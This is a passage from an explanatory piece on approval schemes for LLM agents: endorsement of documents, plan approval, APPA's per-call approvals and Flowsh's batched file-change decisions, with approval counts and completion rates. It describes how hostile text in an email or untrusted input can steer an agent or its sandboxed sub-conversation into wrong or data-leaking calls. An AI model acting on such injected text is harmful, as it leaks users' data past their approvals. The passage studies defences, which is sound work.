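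Separate approvals are therefore safer for someone who reads all eleven, but someone who stops reading after the fifth may be no safer than with endorsement and will have done more work. None of these studies asked people to endorse a document, so it is unknown which method is safer in practice. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of single requests. This may mean people look harder at one large decision, but they also reject plans because they want the work done differently. Approving a plan also differs from endorsing an email, because a plan describes what the agent will do, while an email shows only what someone wrote.

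Endorsement seems reasonable for a list that the user wrote or knows well, but risky for a stranger's email. A designer could instead let the planner read the email, collect the calls it proposes and show them all in one request. The user would make one decision covering only those calls. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approval of a whole plan among the existing ways to reduce fatigue, but most requests in current products still show a single raw command.

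*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) allows no lasting permission. Each approval covers one exact call and changes no labels. The paper proves that no call can release data against the policy without its own approval. The ten jobs would then need ten approvals, although a fixed rule or another model could give them instead of a person. To avoid some approvals, the agent can read untrusted text in a temporary copy of its conversation that returns only an answer from a fixed set. The main conversation keeps its labels, but hostile text can still make the copy choose the wrong answer.

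*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) groups approvals by their effects. The system, from much the same Microsoft group as FIDES, controls agents that run commands on a computer, where one command can change many files. It runs each command on a temporary layer over the real files, then applies the changes automatically if the labels permit them. If not, it lists the protected files that would change and prompts the user for one decision. It holds back forbidden network requests because they can't be undone once sent.

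Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox on office-style work, and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The sandbox asks for approval whenever it cannot guarantee that an action is safe. Flowsh's completion rate was lower than the sandbox's by 7.9 percentage points on office-style work and 9.7 points on Terminal-Bench. Flowsh users can see what a command would change before they decide, but they must accept or reject its file changes together, so rejecting one harmful change also discards the useful ones.
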